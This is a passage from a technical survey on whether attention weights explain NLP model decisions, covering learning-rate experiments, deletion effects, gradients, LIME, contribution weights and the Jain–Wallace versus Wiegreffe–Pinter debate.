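| Subject-verb agreement, 100× | 41.7% → 76.9% | 92.4% → 93.4% | 0.24 → 0.15 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| SQuAD, 20× | 12.7% → 43.0% | 56.1 → 56.9 (F1) | 0.69 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.53 |

The HateXplain baseline classified 89% of its training posts correctly, but the annotated words did not get most of the attention in any test case. Multiplying one learning rate by 30 changed this completely, but test accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, which is within the uncertainty over five runs.

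Sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure how the predicted probability changes when one keeps only the words with the most attention or removes them, respectively. Both measures improved on every dataset, but the evidence is stronger for some datasets than for others. On SQuAD, the gain in comprehensiveness is much larger than the 95% confidence intervals of ±0.03. On subject-verb agreement, the improvements are smaller than the baseline intervals, which are ±0.17 for sufficiency and ±0.14 for comprehensiveness.

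The size of the attention effect also depends on the measure. With attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, the average share on relevant words in subject-verb agreement rose only from 0.10 to 0.19. If more than three quarters of the cases have over half of their attention on these words, the average of the same weights would be at least 0.38, so the two measures evidently describe different distributions.

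The intervention had less effect in deeper models. On HateXplain, the share of cases with attention mostly on annotated words rose from 4.5% to 9.9% with two layers and from 8.9% to 12.9% with four. Accuracy again stayed about the same.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention, or closer agreement with annotators, does not make attention a trustworthy explanation, particularly where the stakes are high. They do not claim that either improves performance. They treat the learning rate as one way to test the mechanism and note that initialization and weight decay might have similar effects.

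### Accurate models that attend to the background

In the models discussed so far, the relevant words have the largest logits, though the models may attend to them too weakly. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) describes accurate models that rank irrelevant parts of the input first. In the paper's task, each input has one foreground segment, which determines the label, and several background segments drawn independently of it. A focus network scores the segments, and a classification network labels their softmax-weighted average. The researchers count how often the foreground segment has the highest score.

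In experiments with two-dimensional segments, nine segments per input and 200 training inputs, the model failed in three different ways. In all three, it reached 100% accuracy but ranked the foreground segment first in only about 70% of the inputs.

In the first example, the focus network treats one of three foreground classes as background. Inputs from that class then have an unusual average, which the classifier learns to recognize. A linear focus network could find the foreground every time, but gradient descent did not reach that solution.

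The basic readout can fail in the same way. Suppose "superb" has a logit of 5 and a sentiment value of 3, "dull" has a logit of −5, and the filler words have a logit of 0 and a sentiment value of −1. The model attends to "superb" in "superb film plot" and to "film" and "plot" in "dull film plot". It gets both labels right by treating the absence of praise as a sign of a negative review. Someone reading the attention weights would conclude that "film" and "plot" made the second review negative, although both words also occur in the first.

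The second failure occurs when the focus network is too simple to separate foreground from background. In Pandey and colleagues' example, the focus network and the classifier are both linear, and no linear focus network can rank the foreground first for every input. But a classifier adapted to a wrong focus network still labels every input correctly.

In the third case, the classifier is powerful enough to work with the plain average. It learns to separate six classes before the focus network becomes useful, which removes the errors that the attention would need to learn from. The same happens in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's equations, but here the final ranking is wrong, with background segments ranked first for three of the six classes.

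These examples are small and were chosen to fail. In a larger test, each input consisted of nine CIFAR-10 images, and one image of a car, plane or bird determined the label. The standard softmax model was 95.0% accurate and ranked that image first in 79.8% of inputs, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

Sparser attention helped only sometimes. Replacing the softmax with sparsemax raised the second figure to 91.4% and left accuracy at 95.8%, while penalizing spread-out weights had no effect on the second figure. When the model averaged features from a later layer instead of the images themselves, sparsemax did no better than the softmax (85.5% against 86.2%), so forcing a model to choose fewer segments does not by itself make it choose the right ones.

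### Averaging words or classifying them one at a time

The uniform twin depends on averaging the words before classifying them. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, compare this method, called soft attention, with two alternatives. Hard attention classifies each token separately and averages the losses, weighted by attention. At test time it uses only the token with the largest weight. The third method also classifies each token separately, but averages the predicted probabilities before taking the loss. That average is the marginal likelihood of a model in which one hidden token determines the label.

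In the four-review corpus, soft attention with uniform weights can bring the loss as close to zero as we like by increasing the magnitudes of the sentiment values of "superb" and "dull". Hard attention cannot, because it sometimes classifies a review from "film", "plot" or "cast" alone. These words occur equally often under both labels, so their average loss is at least ln 2. If the opinion word has weight q, the hard-attention loss is at least (1 − q) ln 2, or 0.46 for uniform weights. The minimum loss for the marginal likelihood is −ln((1 + q)/2), or 0.41 for uniform weights. These two losses can reach zero only when all the attention is on the opinion word.

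To measure the learning signal for attention, Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained classifiers with the weight on the relevant segment held fixed and calculated how much a slightly larger weight would reduce the loss. For soft attention, this signal is strong at first and becomes negligible as the weight grows. For hard attention, it is weak at first, because a classifier trained mostly on irrelevant segments learns little, and becomes strong once the weight is substantial. The marginal likelihood provides a useful signal throughout, but it requires classifying every segment separately.

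The researchers therefore proposed a hybrid that starts with soft attention and then switches to hard attention. They measured how often the weight on the relevant segment and the probability of the correct label were both high, usually meaning above 0.8.

| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Hybrid | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5 images per input | 37.1% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 62.0% |
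| CIFAR-100, 20 images per input | 67.0% | 1.7% | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| HateXplain, plain embeddings | 4.6% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| HateXplain, self-attention below | 9.2% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 19.2% |

On HateXplain with plain embeddings, the hybrid was 54.6% accurate, compared with 51.6% for soft attention. With a self-attention layer below the readout, all methods except the marginal likelihood were between 49% and 50% accurate, even though soft attention met the criterion less than half as often as the other two methods in that range. The hybrid did not improve on soft attention on CIFAR-100 with 20 images, where soft attention already worked well.

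### How this fits with the convergence theorems

The theorems on token selection remove the competition between attention and the sentiment values. Wu and colleagues fix the output vector and freeze the embeddings after one step, so the sentiment values cannot grow to compensate for weak attention. From then on, only changes to the query can lower the loss. Tarzanagh and colleagues also fix the output vector in their main gradient-descent results, and their results on joint training cover only the regularization path.

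On that path, the norm limits clearly favor selection. In the four-review corpus with orthonormal embeddings, selecting "superb" and "dull" gives a label margin three times as large as averaging the three words. An averaging model can match that margin with an output vector three times as long. A norm limit restricts this extra length, but ordinary training without weight decay does not.

Joint training in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's model also puts all the attention on the class-specific words in the limit, at every ratio of learning rates. This happens because the output strength u keeps growing, and by the exact solution above, the logit must then grow without bound. The experiments with diffuse attention are consistent with this result because training can stop long before attention gets close to the limit. With equal learning rates and the values in the earlier table, the class-specific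 words have 44% of the weight at a loss of 0.001 and reach 98% only at a loss of about 3 × 10⁻³⁶, which is lower than any practical training run reaches.

With a fixed output vector, the error signal never disappears, and the weight on the other words falls roughly as 1/t. When the output strength also grows, this weight falls more slowly, as 1/(log t)².

Longer training may not correct the rankings that Pandey and colleagues describe. Once the classifier has adapted to the background segments, those segments have useful scores, and the model makes few errors from which to learn a better ranking. Tarzanagh and colleagues' local convergence result allows for such outcomes even with a fixed output vector, since training can lead the query to select tokens that are only locally optimal.

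The distinction between ranking and weight also matters for the review models in the previous section. Wu and colleagues trained all the parameters of those models together and found larger logits for predictive words. But in the table of learning-rate ratios, the class-specific words have the largest logits in every row, even the one where they get only 12% of the attention weight. A plot of logits can therefore show the predictive words at the top even when the classifier works almost like a plain average.

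## When does an attention weight measure a word's influence on the decision?

Attention weights rank a text's words by influence when the words' sentiment values are all about equally far from the output. If the distances vary widely, a word with a small weight can matter more than a word with a large one. In the one-layer readout, we can calculate exactly how much the output changes when we remove a word and compare that change with the word's attention weight.

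### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Highlighting "superb" in a positive review is plausible whether or not the classifier relied on that word. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would trust reasoning that the model never used.

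They therefore advise against using human judgment to measure faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

There is no consensus on how to measure the quality of explanations, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out. Many tests of faithfulness remove words and check whether the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, give formulas for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two metrics in Vashisht and Ramaswamy's experiments. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted label on text x, and let r be the words that the explanation highlights. Then

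comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness means the model relied on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency means those words are enough for the model's prediction. If a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each metric over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

One study compared several methods on film reviews in which people had marked the supporting evidence. The classifier had an attention readout on top of BERT and a recurrent network. One of the methods, LIME, alters the text many times and records how the output changes.

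| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention matched the human annotations best, but removing the words LIME chose changed the prediction more than removing the words attention chose. The two methods were nearly equal on sufficiency, and attention did much better than random scores on all three measures.

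Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong for some inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They also note that methods that highlight words assume each word contributes independently. The softmax violates this assumption, because removing one word changes the weights of all the others.

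### The effect of removing a word

Suppose we remove token i from the readout. The softmax then redistributes its weight q_i over the other tokens in proportion to their weights. If f₋ᵢ is the output of the remaining tokens, the original output is

f = q_i c_i + (1 − q_i) f₋ᵢ.

Subtracting f₋ᵢ from both sides gives the deletion effect:

f − f₋ᵢ = q_i (c_i − f₋ᵢ).

A positive effect means the token raised the output. The effect equals q_i/(1 − q_i) × (c_i − f), so we can calculate it for every token without running the model again.

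With made-up weights and sentiment values, the output for the text "popular questionable idea" is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × (−2) + 0.2 × 0 = −0.8.

| Word | Attention weight | Sentiment value | Output without the word | Deletion effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| popular | 0.5 | −0.4 | −1.20 | 0.40 |
| questionable | 0.3 | −2 | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| idea | 0.2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

"Popular" has the largest attention weight, but removing "questionable" changes the output more. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that "questionable" made the output more negative while the other two words made it less negative. "Popular" has a slightly negative sentiment value, but it raises the output because it takes weight away from a much more negative word.

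"Questionable" is a better one-word explanation than "popular" by both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which agrees with the deletion result. The model gives the negative label a probability of 0.69. Deleting "questionable" lowers this to 0.57, and deleting "popular" raises it to 0.77, so their comprehensiveness scores are 0.12 and −0.08. Their sufficiency scores are −0.19 and 0.09, where lower is better. The score for "questionable" is negative because the model gives the negative label a higher probability from that word alone than from the full text.

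The same formula helps save memory in language models, which store a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token and may have to discard some of these pairs when the text is long. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *CAOTE* that discarding a token moves an attention head's output by q/(1 − q) times the distance between the token's value vector and the output. They added this formula to three methods that choose which tokens to discard by attention alone. Results on long-text tasks improved overall, by more than 30% for one method.

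Scoring tokens by the effect of deleting them does not always improve much on attention weights. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) also uses deletion effects, but most of its improvement came from estimating which queries the model would use later, and deletion scoring added only a little. Attention weights may therefore approximate deletion effects well in some settings, provided they come from the right query.

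### When the two rankings agree

The factor q_i/(1 − q_i) increases with the attention weight, so attention and deletion rank the words identically if all sentiment values are equally far from the output f. The two rankings also agree in any text of two tokens, because c_i − f₋ᵢ then has the same size for both tokens, namely the distance between their sentiment values. They differ in "popular questionable idea". The factor is 2.3 times as large for "popular" as for "questionable", but the sentiment value of "questionable" is three times as far from the output, so deleting "questionable" changes the output more.

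The attention and deletion rankings also tend to agree on the most important word in the simple texts that Wu and colleagues' theorem covers. Suppose one opinion word has weight q and sentiment value c, and every other word has sentiment value zero. Deleting the opinion word changes the output by qc. Deleting a filler word with weight r changes it by −qc × r/(1 − r), which is smaller in magnitude if r is below one half. If the trained query gives the opinion word the largest weight, that word ranks first by both methods. If a poor query gives the opinion word 0.1 and a filler word 0.4, the filler word ranks higher by attention, but the opinion word still ranks first by deletion.

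In a mixed review, words with the same attention weight can affect the output by different amounts. Suppose "superb", "brilliant" and "moving" each have a sentiment value of 3, "dull" has −3, and each word gets a quarter of the weight. The output is 1.5. Removing one of the positive words lowers it to 1, while removing "dull" raises it to 3, a change three times as large. In general, the value of a word that opposes the prediction is further from the output than that of an equally strong word that supports it, so removing the opposing word has a larger effect when their weights are equal.

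### What the gradient measures

Another common way to explain a prediction is to ask how the output would respond to a small change in a token's embedding. The answer is the gradient that we used for the first training step, with one term from the sentiment value and one from the logit:

q_i v + q_i (c_i − f) p.

The first term has the same direction for every word, and its length is proportional to the attention weight. It measures how much the output would change if the word's sentiment value changed, whatever that value is now. This is why "idea" has a nonzero gradient even though its sentiment value is zero. The coefficient of p in the second term is (1 − q_i) times the deletion effect, so the gradient combines a measure close to the attention weight with one close to the deletion effect.

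How much each part counts depends on the length of the query p. Suppose v has length 1 and is orthogonal to p. If p also has length 1, the gradient has length 0.54 for "popular" and 0.47 for "questionable". If p has length 3 and we adjust the embeddings to keep the logits the same, the gradient has length 0.78 for "popular" and 1.12 for "questionable". The ranking reverses even though the weights, sentiment values and output stay the same.

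The length of the gradient has no sign. A variant called gradient times input restores the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding:

q_i c_i + q_i (c_i − f) a_i.

But this depends on the absolute size of the logits, which does not affect the model's output. If the logits of the three words are 0.92, 0.41 and 0, "popular" gets a score of −0.02. Adding 2 to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the score of "popular" to 0.38. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test by Kindermans and colleagues that checks for this kind of problem by shifting all inputs by a constant.

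### When one word has nearly all the weight

With the longest query in the earlier example, "superb" has 99.5% of the weight in "the film superb". The gradient of the output with respect to the word's logit is only 0.014, because more attention can hardly raise the output. Yet removing the word lowers the output from 2.99 to 0.05. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it doesn't capture most of the effect of attending to "superb".

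Removing a word can have little effect on the output even when its weight is close to 1. Suppose "superb", "excellent" and "film" have weights of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and sentiment values of 3, 3 and 0. If we remove "superb", the weight of "excellent" rises to 0.99, and the output falls by only 0.03. "Superb" is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary, so whether its influence counts as large depends on whether we want to measure sufficiency or necessity.

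### LIME and a model with several heads

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares attention with the gradient and LIME mathematically, in response to a dispute that Jain and Wallace started in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. Its model has one layer with K attention heads, each with its own [CLS] query and output vector, and averages the heads' outputs. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding is therefore the average over heads of the formula above, with separate values of q_i, c_i, f, p and v for each head.

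LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simpler model around it:

1. It chooses at random how many distinct words to remove from the text, and which ones.
2. It replaces every occurrence of these words with [UNK], a placeholder for unknown words.
3. It repeats this many times and records the classifier's output for each altered text.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original.

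Each word's coefficient in the linear model is its importance. Lopardo and colleagues prove that for a word that occurs once, this coefficient is approximately

3/2 × the average over heads of (q_i c_i − q_U c_U),

where c_U is the sentiment value of [UNK] at the same position and q_U is the weight it would get if [UNK] replaced all the words. The approximation requires that no word occurs twice and that the text is short compared with the model's input window, which padding fills up. It also requires the logits to stay bounded as texts get longer, so no word can take a large share of the weight. The formula therefore describes diffuse attention and not the limit in which the query selects one word.

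If there is one head and [UNK] has a sentiment value of zero, LIME ranks words by q_i c_i. For "popular questionable idea", these products are −0.2, −0.6 and 0. Three words are too few for the approximation to be accurate, but the example shows what LIME measures. "Popular" has a negative effect here, whereas deletion gave it a positive one, because LIME compares the word with a neutral placeholder that still takes up attention. Replacing "popular" with a placeholder that has the same logit changes the output from −0.8 to −0.6, while deleting it changes the output to −1.2.

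LIME gives little importance to a word whose sentiment value is zero, even if the word gets a lot of attention, and Lopardo and colleagues consider this an advantage. But such a word still pulls the output toward zero, an effect that LIME's formula leaves out. Removing "idea", for example, moves the output from −0.8 to −1.0.

A text containing the words "popular" and "questionable" illustrates how the explanation methods differ. In the trained classifier, "popular" had the highest attention weight, whether the weights were averaged across heads or the maximum was taken. All the methods tested gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that its contribution was negative.

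The paper concludes that the gradient and LIME can provide more useful insights than attention weights alone, although no method is entirely satisfactory. The formulas support the claim that attention weights leave out the output vector and the sign, but they do not show that LIME's ranking is more faithful in practice. The paper does not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency, but DeYoung and colleagues' results on film reviews favour LIME on comprehensiveness.

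### Adding the value vectors to the weights

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed vector, which is what the head averages. A token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is very short.

In a pretrained BERT tested on 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separator token [SEP] had large attention weights but short vectors, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.69. Frequent words also had shorter vectors, though not smaller weights. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight.

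They also used a German-to-English translation model to identify which words in the two languages correspond. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and using the product of weight and length reduced it to 25.0%. This is evidence that the lengths contain useful information, but agreement with human word alignments does not directly measure faithfulness.

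In the basic readout, a long vector has no effect on the output if it is orthogonal to v. Length also doesn't measure how a vector relates to the others. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) makes this point about discarding tokens: the resulting error depends on how far a token's value vector lies from the rest of the output, not just on the vector's length.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore also account for direction. They multiply the attention weight by the length of the token's value vector divided by the length of the output vector, and by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The product is positive if the token supports the output's direction and negative if it opposes it, and the products sum to 1 over all tokens. For the basic model, whose output is a single number, the formula becomes q_i c_i/f.

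| Measure | popular | questionable | idea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Deletion effect | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.20 |
| Replacement with a neutral token | −0.20 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Weight times size of sentiment value | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Contribution weight | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

Contribution weights are hard to interpret when positive and negative words nearly cancel. If "superb" adds 1.5 to the output and "dull" subtracts 1.4, the output is 0.1 and their contribution weights are 15 and −14.

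Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure, contribution weights, on four language models with seven to eight billion parameters. They ranked the tokens in each layer, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. Contribution weights identified important and unimportant tokens better than attention weights did, whether or not the attention weights were combined with vector lengths. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. However, the test is better suited to contribution weights than to the deletion effect, because setting a value vector to zero without changing the other attention weights removes exactly the term that contribution weights measure in that layer.

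Contribution weights differed most from attention weights for the first token of a text. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this token received 71% of the attention on average but had a contribution weight of 14%. The researchers excluded such tokens from the main removal tests because removing them disrupts the model regardless of their meaning. For all other tokens, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying attention weights by relative length raised this to 58%, and using the cosine instead raised it to 83%.

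### Models with several layers

The deletion formula removes one vector from the final average. If an earlier layer has mixed information between tokens, removing that vector is not the same as removing a word from the text. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this mixing is a likely reason attention weights often fail as explanations. The weights apply to vectors that represent words in context, but readers interpret them as weights on the words themselves.

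The difference can be large, as in the earlier negation example, where "good" has a sentiment value of 2 on its own and −2 after "not", and "not" has a value of 0. With equal weights, the output for "not good" is −1. Removing the vector at "not" from the average changes the output to −2, so its deletion effect is 1. Removing the word "not" from the text changes the output to 2, so the effect is −3. The first effect includes only how the 0 at "not" makes the average less negative, and leaves out how "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

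In deeper models, we therefore have to remove the word from the input and rerun the whole model. LIME also alters the input, so it captures these indirect effects, and a gradient calculated back to the input embeddings captures them for small changes. Vector lengths and contribution weights measure a token's role within a layer, not a word's effect on the final prediction.

Attention may still be related to a word's overall effect. Lopardo and colleagues trained a six-layer classifier on IMDB reviews and compared LIME's coefficients with the average attention in the first layer. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the coefficients. They interpreted this as a significant relationship, but it comes from a single review.

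### Weaknesses of deletion and LIME

Deleting words one at a time can underestimate the influence of words with similar meanings. Suppose the words in "superb brilliant film" have attention weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 and sentiment values of 3, 3 and 0. The output is 2.7. Removing either opinion word lowers it by 0.25, but removing "film" raises it by 0.30. By this measure, "film" matters most, even though it is a filler word and is correctly ranked last by attention weight. Removing both opinion words lowers the output by 2.7, over five times the sum of their separate effects.

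We can avoid this problem by deleting groups of words. A lemma in *DropKV* (2026) extends the formula to any set of tokens. In the basic readout, the effect of deleting a set is its total weight times the difference between the set's weighted average sentiment value and the output of the remaining tokens. But a text with T tokens has 2^T sets, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

Altered texts can also be unlike any text in the training data. LIME chooses the number of words to replace uniformly at random, so on average it replaces about half of the distinct words in a review. Its formula assumes settings that give these heavily altered texts almost as much weight as texts with one missing word. The model's output on such a text may depend more on how it handles unusual input than on how it uses the original words. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also apply the trained model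 to incomplete texts, so they have the same weakness and may favour LIME as a result.

LIME's results also depend on the placeholder, [UNK]. If [UNK] has a negative sentiment value, replacing a neutral word with it lowers the output, so the neutral word appears positive. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the placeholder's embedding carefully.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, since it has to define what it means for a word to be absent or which changes to the text count as small. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also warn that people can manipulate a model to produce misleading explanations while hardly changing its predictions. They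 propose that researchers report the reference and the alterations they used along with the scores.

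## What have tests of attention as an explanation found?

In recurrent networks, researchers could often change or remove the largest attention weights without changing the classifier's decision. In models that read each word without context, the weights agreed much better with other measures of a word's influence. Most of these tests date from 2019 and 2020 and used LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. A bidirectional LSTM reads a text in both directions, so the hidden state (the vector at each position) can contain information from the whole text. An attention readout with a learned query then takes a weighted average of the hidden states.

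### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains predictions, it should agree with other measures of importance. They compared attention with a gradient measure and with leave-one-out, which deletes a word and reruns the model. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For "popular questionable idea", attention and the size of the deletion effect agree on two of three pairs, so τ is 0.33.

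| Dataset | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | No context, gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST film sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |

On IMDB, attention and the gradient rank about 69% of word pairs in the same order in the LSTM and about 83% in the model without context. That model transforms each word's embedding separately, so it is close to the basic readout.

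Part of its higher correlation comes from how Jain and Wallace calculated gradients, because they held the attention weights fixed. In the basic readout, their measure then ranks words by the attention weight itself times the size of the sentiment value.

One objection is that τ counts every pair equally, including the many pairs of unimportant words whose order is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. In most datasets, these two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention did with either. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends more on words with large values. For its LSTMs, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.55 on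 Yelp. Attention therefore looks better if only the top few words matter.

A more basic problem is that a low correlation shows that two measures differ, but not which of them is wrong. *Order in the Court* (2021) refers to such disagreement in its subtitle, "Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement". The gradient and the deletion effect can disagree even in a one-layer readout, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their reference measures are not the ground truth.

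### Changing the weights of a trained model

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained models. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. This change was small for many texts, even when one word originally had a large weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the predicted probability by at most 0.01.

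In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Attention weights that emphasized "was" instead gave the same output, a probability of 0.01 for the positive label. Jain and Wallace therefore conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) object that the trained model would never produce these alternative weights. Training adjusts the attention and the other layers together, but the search changes the attention weights alone. Jain and Wallace concede that the alternative weights might be unlikely under the model's own attention component.

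Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the search has too much freedom. An IMDB review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces them to one number. Since the weights sum to 1, they can vary in 178 dimensions, and keeping the output fixed removes only one. The search can also change the probability by up to 0.01, which allows a larger change in the output when the model is confident. For example, a probability of 0.998 corresponds to an output f of 6.2, which can fall to 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01.

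In the basic readout, how much the weights can change without affecting the output depends on the sentiment values. In "superb brilliant film", with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, moving all of the weight on "brilliant" to "superb" leaves the output unchanged because both words have a sentiment value of 3. In "the film superb", no other word can replace "superb", and any weights that keep the probability within 0.01 of its original value must give "superb" at least 74% of the weight. Alternative weights can therefore exist simply because a review contains several equally good reasons for its label.

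Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, measured how changing the attention weights affects accuracy. The last row of the table is for SNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Uniform weights in training and testing | Uniform weights in testing only | Shuffled weights in testing |
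| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 83.4% | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7% | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7% | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7% | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |

On IMDB and Yelp, a model trained with uniform attention weights did almost as well as one trained with learned weights. But a model trained with learned weights did worse when they were removed after training. Shuffling them raised the IMDB error rate from 9.3% to 14.4%. So the task hardly requires learned attention weights, but a model trained with them depends on them to some extent.

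### Removing the words with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest, as in the deletion formula, then checked whether the predicted class changed. They used IMDB reviews labeled with one of ten ratings, Yelp and Amazon reviews labeled with one of five, and Yahoo Answers questions labeled with one of ten topics.

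Some of their models followed Yang and colleagues' hierarchical design, in which the final attention layer weights sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the predicted class stayed the same in at least 84% of the texts in each dataset.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the predicted class changed. In networks that applied attention to individual words after a recurrent layer, they often had to remove a large share of a text with hundreds of words. They compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In every model with a layer that mixes information across words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

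The predicted class may change only after many words are removed, even when attention chose the right words. If a review contains ten words of praise, removing the most influential one leaves nine others. Serrano and Smith also suggest that the evidence for a class is often spread over a document.

Attention is at a further disadvantage in this test because the weights have no sign. Suppose a review contains these four words:

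| Word | Attention weight | Sentiment value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dull | 0.30 | −3 |
| superb | 0.25 | 3 |
| brilliant | 0.25 | 3 |
| film | 0.20 | −0.1 |

The output is 0.58, so the prediction is positive. If we remove words in order of attention weight, "dull" goes first, which raises the output to 2.11. The prediction becomes negative only after we also remove "superb" and "brilliant". If we instead rank the words by attention weight times gradient, which here is the weight times the sentiment value, "superb" comes first, and removing it alone changes the output to −0.23. Serrano and Smith found that ranking by this product often reversed the decision with the fewest removals. Their results show that attention is a poor guide to which words would reverse a decision if removed, but a large weight can still be appropriate for a word that counts against the decision.

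### Training a model to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the attention and the rest of the model together. They first trained LSTMs with uniform attention, which lowered the F1 score from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. On two news datasets, uniform attention did about as well as learned attention, so they excluded these from further tests. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether attention explains a model that performs as well without learning it. But this is still a problem for someone reading the weights, because the model produces them whether or not learning them improves its predictions.

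"Attention is not not Explanation" also measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Eight models with different random starts had similar attention on SST. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, attention varied a lot between runs for negative cases, so finding different weights that gave similar predictions for those cases was less surprising.

In their main test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM, the adversary, to match the original model's outputs while attending as differently as possible. They measured the difference in attention weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has a maximum of 0.693. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, slightly above the original's. Another reached 0.691 with an F1 score of 0.888. On SST, the adversary could change its attention to nearly any degree with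 little effect on its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that Jain and Wallace's searches had exaggerated how easy it is to change the weights, but their own results confirm that models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions.

They then asked whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original ones. They gave each set of weights to a model that processes each word without context, and trained the rest of that model. The table shows the model's F1 scores.

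| Attention weights | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free model itself | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the adversary | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked best, so they pick out words that are informative on their own. The result is weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words, because it reads the whole review before assigning weights and could also convey part of its decision by favouring words that agree with it. The adversary's weights were much worse than uniform ones, although the adversary was accurate. It can attend to an uninformative word and still classify the review correctly because the hidden state at that position contains information from other words.

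Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does not refute it. They accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique explanation makes sense under a stricter definition, which requires understanding how the model uses its inputs. Jain and Wallace would prefer a model to highlight all the plausible reasons, but they accept that others may be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

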